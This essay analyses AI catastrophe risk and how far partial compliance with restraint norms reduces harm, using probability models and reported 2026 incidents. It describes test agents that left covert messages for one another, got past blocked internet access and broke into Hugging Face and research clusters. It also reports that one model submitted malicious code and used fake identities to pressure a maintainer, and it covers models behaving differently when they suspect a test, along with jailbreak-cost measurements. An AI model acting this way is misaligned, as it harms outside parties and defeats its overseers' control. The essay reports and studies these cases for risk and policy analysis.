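AI is usually compared to Bostrom's type 1, since in both cases one actor can harm everybody. But the danger in type 1 comes from the small number of people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too, and Bostrom proposes close surveillance because those people have to be found. The shop owner, by contrast, wants more profit and has misjudged what his agent will do to get it, which is closer to type 0.

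Bostrom illustrates type 0 with two nuclear tests. Before the first, in 1945, physicists correctly concluded that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. These experts had every reason to get the answer right. Each new deployer of a maximizing AI agent would be making a similar judgement, probably with less expertise, and a law aimed only at malicious people would miss nearly all of these deployers.

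### Catastrophes that need many systems

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an AI catastrophe would probably not follow the stereotype of a single powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He described two alternatives. In one, humans slowly lose control. In the other, society comes to depend on many AI systems, some of which have learned in training to seek influence. These systems behave well while it benefits them, until a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack sets off failures in many of them at once and people can't regain control.

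In this second story, no single system has to be able to defeat humanity. The premise about capability is therefore much easier to satisfy, but one defector with one agent could not cause a catastrophe. Similar training would make the agents fail together, as in the earlier example of a hundred agents built on one model.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, has since named the two kinds of catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms. The four-premise argument concerns only decisive risk, so someone can reject it and still expect a catastrophe.

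The introduction to AI governance from AI Safety Fundamentals, a course programme run by BlueDot, describes two routes by which humanity could permanently lose power. One organization could deploy a "highly capable" AI with harmful goals, or many businesses, though perhaps only a small portion of the total, could deploy "somewhat capable" ones. The second route depends on a threshold. If there were 10,000 businesses and it took 500 defectors to cause the catastrophe, 96% compliance would prevent it and 94% would not. Preventing a catastrophe by this route therefore does not require complete compliance, but it could still require a high rate.

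The choice between the two routes depends a good deal on how far the most capable agent is ahead of the others. If one system can do things that no other can detect or resist, a single defector is enough to cause a catastrophe. A single agent would find it harder to do serious harm without being detected or stopped if dozens of developers had agents of similar ability.

### Two incidents in July 2026

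Bostrom and Christiano wrote before any AI agent could break into a well-run company's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents doing so in July 2026, during a test by OpenAI. Each agent had to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI had blocked internet access and meant the agents to work separately. They found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of this.

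Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and as they put in more effort, some tried increasingly risky methods.

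Most of the agents already had the correct flag. Some had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had used the intended weakness, so they kept attacking for days in case the flag alone didn't count. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra attacks couldn't have raised their scores. This is much like Bostrom's paperclip counter. The goal could be completed, but the agents weren't sure they had completed it, and nothing limited how far they would go to make sure.

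Some agents found the messages and refused to join in, and one described the activity in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another paused because it recognized that it shouldn't harm a real outside system, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". Because the agents influenced one another, a calculation that treated each one as an independent risk would be wrong.

The incident also makes the distinction between one agent and many less clear. The agents pooled their discoveries and divided up the work, which let them do more than any one of them could have done alone, but they all belonged to a single company. One defector could likewise run thousands of agents, so p has to account for whatever they can do together.

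People stopped the attack, but not quickly. An OpenAI team had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't know how significant those messages were. The security team happened to erase the messages when it rebuilt the shared service, and the agents soon set up a new message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

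OpenAI has a monitoring system that reads its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculated afterwards that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Ordinary precautions would have made the risk much lower, but a defector might not take them.

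The second incident happened later that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had left internet access on and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

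In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour, but the agents had been taking such actions since 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, since no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

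A mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, which might excuse overstepping in those runs. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off other people's systems, since it thought models with safety training didn't need to be told.

### Would clearer instructions have stopped it?

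In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the attack, this time without an internet connection, and edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relies on during a long task. Their 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack cut the rate from 100% to 12% (three of 25 samples).

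Mythos 5 seemed able to recognise the harm. When the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation were poor and always favoured carrying on. The researchers think the drive to complete the task probably shaped its reasoning, although they say their evidence for this is indirect.

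They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and the risk varied widely by model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including the newer Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or less.

The lower figures may understate how often these models would attack. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where it was easier. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses from its tools were fake, so it may act differently when it thinks they are real.

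Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of its own records for similar behaviour. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth case elsewhere, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. The four cases amount to about one per 120 million transcripts. This rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from situations with much less opportunity for a break-in. AISI's 21% figure for Mythos 5 came from a test with a difficult task, an open internet connection and no filters.

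### A network without defenders

Both July incidents were surprising because of what the agents were inclined to do. A test that AISI published in December measured only capability, since the agents were told to attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had given the network stronger security than its earlier ones and had not deliberately left a way in. An AI model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

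GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the runs were independent, a true success rate below 78% is unlikely, at the 95% confidence level. The five hours in the headline is well below the median. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those costs, money would hardly limit how many deployers could try.

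But the network had no staff or AI system to respond to an attack, only automated protection on its computers. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services most organizations rely on. The models only had to recover one administrator's credentials. The result is good evidence that an agent can get through strong but unattended security, but it doesn't show that nobody would stop the agent, because the test was designed without anyone to do so.

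A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. A model at this level would still satisfy only part of the second premise. Breaking into critical systems could do enormous damage, but a lasting catastrophe would also require an agent to keep control of them or do harm that people couldn't recover from.

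### Why these results don't give a value for p

The 21% and 60% figures are the chance that an agent tries something harmful in one difficult test, whereas p is the chance that a catastrophe results from anything a defector runs in a year, so neither figure is an estimate of p. Most of the attempts would have compromised a single project or company if they had succeeded.

The number of runs also matters. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a deployer who makes 1,000 runs a year has a p of 0.1%, while one who makes a million has a p of 63%. A single large company could therefore be in the weakest-link range even if each of its runs is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

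The absence of a catastrophe so far isn't very reassuring either. AISI's 122 runs produced none, but the chance per run could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence, and another 122 runs at that rate would almost certainly produce one. When a large number of trials produces no catastrophe, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. For Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, that is about six in a billion, so a company whose agents ran a billion times a year could still expect about six catastrophes a year at the upper limit. Nobody thinks the true rate is that high, but they think so for reasons other than the count.

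The testing conditions could bias an estimate in either direction. OpenAI and AISI had removed safeguards that ordinary users can't remove, so the results are a poor guide to everyday use. They may be a better guide to how defectors' agents would behave, since some defectors would remove the safeguards on purpose. But outsiders defeated or reported some of the attacks, and a defector's agent would encounter such people too. The fourth premise remains untested because nobody can run an experiment on whether civilization would recover.

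### Agents that overstepped a bounded task

None of the agents in these cases had an open-ended goal. Each had a flag or a password to find and could have stopped once it found it, whereas the unbounded shop agent would always have a reason to continue. The July incidents can't confirm the first premise's prediction that maximizing agents will seek resources and resist shutdown, because no such agent took part. AISI notes that its agents did not try to break out of their isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems.

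The incidents do show that an agent can seek access, credentials and allies to complete a small task. OpenAI had limited both the goal and the agents' access, and the agents got around the limits on access. AISI had limited only the goal. Neither organization set out to run a maximizing agent, so both would count as compliant in the last section's calculations, which assumed that compliant deployers add no risk.

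If compliant deployers carry a smaller risk of their own, p_0, and there are n deployers of whom k defect, the total becomes

1 − (1 − p)^k(1 − p_0)^(n − k).

Suppose each of 100 deployers has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if it doesn't comply (p = 0.01) and a 0.1% chance if it does (p_0 = 0.001). The total yearly risk is then 63% if nobody complies, 13.5% if 95 comply, and 9.5% if all 100 do. With 95 complying, the compliant deployers together pose more risk than the five defectors, who would account for only 4.9% on their own. Halving p_0 through better monitoring or firmer stopping rules would reduce the risk from 13.5% to 9.3%, slightly more than persuading the last five defectors to comply would.

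## What does partial compliance buy when harms add up?

Most of the harm that AI agents can do falls well short of a catastrophe, and much of it simply adds up. If each of k defectors does harm h in a year, the total is

H = kh.

If 100 shop owners tell their agents only to raise profit, and each agent misleads customers into overpaying by a total of £10,000 a year, the agents together cost the public £1 million a year. If 50 of the owners switch to limited-ambition agents that mislead nobody, the cost falls to £500,000.

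Some harms, such as price-fixing, don't add up this neatly because they require two parties. A hundred defecting shops can form 4,950 pairs, but 50 can form only 1,225, so halving the number of defectors could remove about three quarters of the price-fixing.

### Computer crime in late 2026

Computer crime is probably the best current example of harm that grows with the number of people doing it. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally meant for authorized security testing that let AI agents do much of the work of a break-in. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently,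 but they exploit familiar weaknesses, and the tools give them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, likewise attributes the growing threat to scale and not to new kinds of attack.

Companies in Japan have to report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. They reported 212 cases of unauthorized access in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about ten in September to about 52 in those 16 days.

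The number of attackers need not have risen fivefold. As *Double Trouble* (2026) points out, one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, and each may file a report. The article says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI but doesn't give a share. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, explains that such a share is hard to find because in many incidents the technical records don't show whether the attacker used AI.

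The British and Japanese figures also concern attacks by people who use agents, not harm from maximizing agents. A criminal who tells an agent to copy one company's customer list has given it a bounded task, which a restraint norm wouldn't forbid, although criminal law does. The figures are still useful because they show how harm from many separate parties combines.

The value of h varies enormously among the Japanese leaks. Leaks since April affected about 260 million people, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), though that total counts many people more than once and leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. Six of the 2,094 incidents affected more than 10 million people each, so 0.3% of the incidents account for at least 23% of the total. A measure that halved all the other leaks but missed those six would reduce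 the total by at most 38%.

Harms can also overlap. The NCSC describes AI agents as exhaustive searchers, so several attackers may well find the same weakness. Suppose each attacker has a 5% chance of finding a company's weakness in a year. By the formula for k defectors, halving the number of attackers from 100 to 50 cuts the chance of a break-in only from 99% to 92%. If the company is better protected and each attacker's chance is only 0.1%, the same reduction in attackers nearly halves the risk.

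### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The accumulative risk from the last section starts with harms of this ordinary size. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how disruptions from many AI systems could weaken economies, governments and public trust until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. In its scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents after years of convincing fakes, data theft, mass surveillance and unemployment. Markets crash, a divided public can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

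Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission does little by itself. In her account, the disruptions add up but also amplify one another, and the collapse comes after they pass critical thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk that involves many agents. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the thresholds are, so a government can't use her argument to work out how much compliance would be enough.

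What it depends on is easier to see in a small model. Suppose that each defector adds one unit of damage a year, that society repairs a share r of the accumulated damage D each year, and that collapse follows when D reaches 400. Then

D next year = (1 − r)D + k.

If r is constant, the damage levels off at k/r. The table gives the year in which the damage reaches 400, starting from zero. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on repair.

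| Defectors | No repair | 10% repaired each year | 10% repaired, but only 5% once damage passes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| 30 | 14 | Never | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | Never | Never |
| 10 | 40 | Never | Never |

Without repair, halving the number of defectors doubles the time before the collapse, but only full compliance prevents it. With 10% repair, the same halving more than triples the time, and compliance by 60 of 100 deployers prevents the collapse. Partial compliance therefore achieves more when damage is repaired than when harms simply add up. Some damage is harder to repair than other damage, since a person can change a stolen password but not a stolen medical history.

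The last column is closest to Kasirzadeh's view, since she expects a society's capacity to correct itself to shrink as damage accumulates. In that column, preventing the collapse takes 80% compliance instead of 60%, and it matters when deployers comply. Twenty defectors don't cause a collapse if there were never more than 20. But if the damage has already passed 200, the same 20 can push it on towards 400, and it would fall back below 200 only if fewer than ten defectors remained. So the threshold can be a point after which the same level of compliance no longer leads to recovery, rather than a single disaster.

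Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

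*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any such shock. In its account, economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and workers spend much of that on things they want. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would depend less on workers, and governments less on taxing them. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. People might eventually lack the money, votes or bargaining power to reverse the change.

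The first steps of this process look additive, since each company that replaces its staff takes away a little human income. Later steps probably aren't, because companies can spend their profits from AI on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible" but, like Kasirzadeh, give no figure for the point of no return. They suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of national output and the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make.

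Even full compliance with a restraint norm might do little about this danger. An agent that does a bookkeeper's job and stops when the accounts balance replaces the bookkeeper just as a maximizing agent would. Kulveit and colleagues note that people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. To prevent that, a norm would have to limit how much work and decision-making people hand over, not only how ambitious each agent is.

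Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that slows it, so societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the model above, opposition would reduce the number of defectors or speed up repair as the damage grew. The criticism is slightly unfair to both works. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that opposition might backfire, because people who ask the state to protect their incomes become more dependent on it. But the conclusion depends on the harmful feedback being stronger than the opposition, and neither work shows that it would be.

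### When the activity moves elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues also expect that those who give in to competitive pressure will eventually displace those who resist it. For a restraint norm, this pressure appears as leakage. Let c be the compliance rate, weighted by each party's share of the harmful activity, and let L be the share of the restrained activity that moves to unrestrained suppliers. Compliance stops c at its source, but cL starts again elsewhere, so harm falls by

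c − cL = c(1 − L).

With 60% compliance and a third of the stopped activity leaking, 60 of every 100 units stop and 20 of those reappear, for a 40% cut. With 90% compliance and two thirds leaking, the cut is only 30%. If all the stopped activity leaks, there is no cut.

L will probably change as more suppliers comply. If one unrestrained supplier can serve everybody, all the activity can move there, and harm stays at its original level until that supplier complies too. This is the same pattern as in a strict weakest-link problem, even though each agent can do only a small amount of harm. In a milder case, people who lose their old supplier find an unrestrained one only as often as such suppliers occur in the market. Then L = 1 − c, and harm falls by a fraction c², so half compliance removes 25% of the harm and 90% compliance removes 81%.

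Software makes the worse case more likely. When one country limits carbon emissions, steelmakers elsewhere need years to build new plants, but a supplier of AI agents can take on new customers as fast as it can rent computers. People can also run a downloadable model without any supplier's ongoing permission.

The formula also assumes that activity does as much harm after it moves as before. If w is the harm per unit at the new supplier, relative to the old one, the reduction becomes

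c(1 − Lw).

With 60% compliance and full leakage (L = 1) to a supplier whose weaker agents do half as much harm (w = 0.5), harm still falls by 30%. But w can be greater than 1, for example if the new supplier has fewer safeguards. With w = 2 and L = 0.6, the same 60% compliance would raise harm by 12%. A norm increases harm whenever Lw is greater than 1.

Some evidence suggests that attackers use whatever suppliers they can get. Martin reports that the NCSC links the falling cost of attacks to cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to AI services. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC thought it almost certain that most cyber threat groups outside the leading ones would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Neither document gives a value for L, because many of these attackers may never have tried a better-protected model.

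A supplier also cannot easily work out L from its own records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in relation to Anthropic's misuse reports that the company sees only what people do with its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring. A fall in recorded misuse could mean that attackers stopped or that they switched to other models.

### A price for the weakest model

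FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has measured how cheaply an attacker could find a model with weaker safeguards. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The attacks were meant to bypass the models' safeguards and get help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. These safeguards differ from limits on an agent's ambition, but they raise the same question of what happens when some suppliers are strict and others aren't.

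A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues called one universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled candidates and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
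|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because no attack on those two models succeeded. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would probably have to spend at least that much to find it by this method.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, concludes from the gap that the safety of all the models together depends greatly on the weakest ones within reach. According to the summary, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, and may give up, attract the attention of security staff, or find a model that helps. In the leakage formula, the two strong models might refuse every attacker and still leave the total harm unchanged.

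The test measured what it would cost attackers to move, assuming they had FAR.AI's own tools, but not whether they actually move. Timm and colleagues treat the costs as a comparison between models, not as prices that any attacker would pay. They also didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate or would have helped someone do real damage.

Other limitations make the weaker models look safer than they are. The researchers left out some of the more powerful kinds of attack. They also used an AI model to grade the answers. Compared with human judgements on 600 attempts, it missed 23.6% of the real successes but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. Better grading would probably raise the counts for Grok and Gemini without closing the gap. The same omissions mean the two strong models may have weaknesses that this test couldn't find.

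### How much does a weak supplier undo?

Full leakage is an extreme assumption, because switching models takes effort and risks detection. The $58 and $278 would deter hardly anyone, but an attacker without FAR.AI's tools would also need time and skill, and might give up or be noticed after any refused attempt. Suppose that attackers try models in random order until they find a weak one, and that each strong model permanently stops 20% of the attackers who try it. If two of four models are strong, 13% of attackers never succeed. If three of the four are strong, 26% never do, and with nine strong models out of ten the figure is 55%. These reductions are well above zero but well below the 50%, 75% and 90% that would match the share of strong models.

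An attacker who already knows which model is weakest doesn't have to search for it. A public ranking makes the weakest model easier to identify, although FAR.AI withheld operational details of the successful attacks and gave the developers a fuller version before publication. The ranking also pressures the lowest-ranked developers to improve, so it could increase leakage at first and reduce it later.

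It also matters whether a weaker supplier's agents can do as much harm. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their developers' flagship models, so an attacker who moved to one of them may have given up little capability. The attacks the NCSC describes exploit familiar weaknesses and don't seem to need the best models, so w is probably close to 1 for those attacks. w should be lower for harm that only the most capable agents can do, at least until openly downloadable models catch up.

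A norm that only some suppliers follow reduces harm until the users they turn away find substitutes. Suppose suppliers with 60% of the activity restrain a new capability, and everyone they turn away finds an equally good substitute after six months. Over two years, the norm prevents 60% of the harm for a quarter of the time, or 15% of the total. That is a modest reduction if harms only add up. The delay could be worth much more if people used the six months to repair damage or fix weaknesses before harm reached a threshold.

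Detection is harder to weigh. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* refers to a cyber espionage campaign, run with unusually autonomous AI tools, that the company disrupted in November 2025. Martin also reports that current attack programs are noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. But a supplier can monitor only its own service. If strict suppliers drive attackers to models that run on the attackers' own computers, only the victims can notice the attack, which raises w. Attackers who stay with a monitored service may be the less capable ones.

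Leakage also differs by type of harm. FAR.AI's automated search found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in nearly every field except biology, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. Gleave is fairly optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, and results in biology give this view some support. Timm and colleagues' expert candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, so a developer can close such a gap from one version to the next.

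In cyberattacks, where the gap remains, improving the two weak models would reduce leakage far more than further work on the two strong ones. In the search example, strengthening one weak model raises the share of attackers who never succeed from 13% to 26%. Strengthening both raises it to 100% if attackers can't reach a fifth model.

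## Who has to comply, and is that group growing?

The attackers in the last example could run out of models because only four existed. A restraint norm is likewise easier to enforce when few deployers can cause the harm it aims to prevent. Universal compliance means compliance by every deployer able to cause that harm, not by everyone who uses AI, and the number of such deployers depends on the harm.

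Almost any shop can run an agent that misleads its customers, but far fewer deployers could use one to take over a well-protected company network. The two models that took over AISI's hardest simulated network both came from OpenAI, so the deployers capable of this in December 2026 were OpenAI, its customers to the extent its safeguards allowed, and any company or state with a comparable system.

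A company that keeps a model on its own servers can set limits for its customers. A million shop owners may each choose their agents' goals, but if they all rent the same model, its supplier can refuse to run any agent without a spending limit. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, counts only four substantive suppliers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. It describes a much more crowded field for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a harm requires the newest closed models, near-universal compliance could therefore mean an agreement among a handful of firms and the states that regulate them. But if a downloadable model is enough to cause the harm, everyone with the hardware to run one has to comply.

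### Why somebody defects in a large group

Suppose that each of n capable deployers independently defects with probability q. The chance that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

This is the earlier formula for catastrophes with q in place of p, the per-defector risk. A deployer causes a catastrophe only if it defects and its agent then goes badly wrong. The probability of both is qp, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − qp)^n. The table uses q = 0.02 and p = 0.1, except in the last column, which gives the highest q that keeps the chance of any defection at 10%.

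| Capable deployers | Average number of defectors | Chance of at least one | Risk of catastrophe | Highest q for a 10% chance of any defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 9.5% | 0.21% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 33% | 0.05% |

Deployers who each comply with 98% probability are reliable by most standards. That is enough for a group of five, which has about a 90% chance of full compliance if its members act independently. In a group of 200, each deployer would have to be about 40 times less likely to defect to give the group the same chance.

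Defections probably aren't independent, though. A well-enforced law could keep all deployers compliant, and one visible defection could prompt others. AI Safety Fundamentals describes how this might happen. A deployer that expects a rival to cut corners has a reason to do so first, even if it fully understands the danger, because it may think its own version would be safer. For the same average q, this correlation makes it more likely that nobody defects, but also more likely that several do if anyone does. It helps most in the strict weakest-link case, where a second defector adds no harm.

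### The most optimistic deployer decides

Greed would explain some defections, but a large group can produce defectors even if everyone in it is honest and wants the best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several parties could each take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a powerful agent. The action has a true value V, the same whoever takes it. Each party estimates V with some random error and acts if its estimate is above zero.

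If V is negative, nobody should act, but a single party that overestimates V by enough will go ahead anyway. The average estimate of a large group tends to be accurate, while its highest estimate tends to be too high, and the highest one decides. Let F(x) be the probability that a party's error is below x. Each party then wrongly acts with probability q = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of n parties does so is

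1 − F(−V)^n.

If parties' estimates of an action's value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each party has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one party acts is about 50% with four parties and 97% with 20. The 2% defection rate in the table corresponds to an action with a value of about −2. So even when running a maximizing agent is clearly a bad idea, with a value two standard deviations below zero, at least one of 50 well-meaning deployers will probably judge it worthwhile. On average, the most optimistic of five parties overestimates the value by 1.2 units, the most optimistic of 50 by 2.2, and the most optimistic of 200 by 2.7.

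One of the paper's examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The secret came out when the group that knew it grew to include people with a different view of the public interest.

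The model assumes that the parties make their errors independently. If 200 deployers all rely on the same safety test, they will mostly be right or wrong together, so adding more deployers changes little. Sharing a test weakens the curse, but it leaves everyone exposed to a mistake in the test.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, one of which is for a party to discount its own estimate of an action's value by asking what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same action and declined. In their example, where an action is as likely to be good as bad, a party acting alone could act on any estimate above zero. Two parties who both reason this way should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on one above 1. But the calculation requires a party to know roughly how many others there are, which is difficult once anyone can download a capable model.

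Another remedy is to let the group decide, by a vote or through existing laws. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. National law works less well for a risk that crosses borders, since the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. The curse then applies to governments instead of companies. Governments are a smaller group, but a vote among five countries does little if one of them intends to go ahead regardless.

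The same arithmetic applies to blocking an action. If 50 governments must all ratify a restraint treaty before it takes effect, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 64% chance of never taking effect. Requiring unanimity protects against early defectors but gives every government a veto.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't favour conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. Dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse pushed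 them closer to the right amount of dissent.

The objection is a good reason not to demand conformity on every new use of AI. Most bad experiments do limited damage, and the benefits of the good ones can more than outweigh it. The objection is weaker for a catastrophe that people couldn't recover from, because no later success could make up for it.

### When the leader matters more than the laggard

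In the unilateralist's curse, one careless party is enough to cause harm wherever it ranks in the field, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the winner's carelessness matters. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

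A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

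s = µ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 20%.

The next table gives the risk of disaster at e = 1. A higher µ means skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

| µ | Two teams, no information | Five teams, no information | Two teams, each knows its own capability | Five teams, each knows its own capability |
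|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 33% | 67% |
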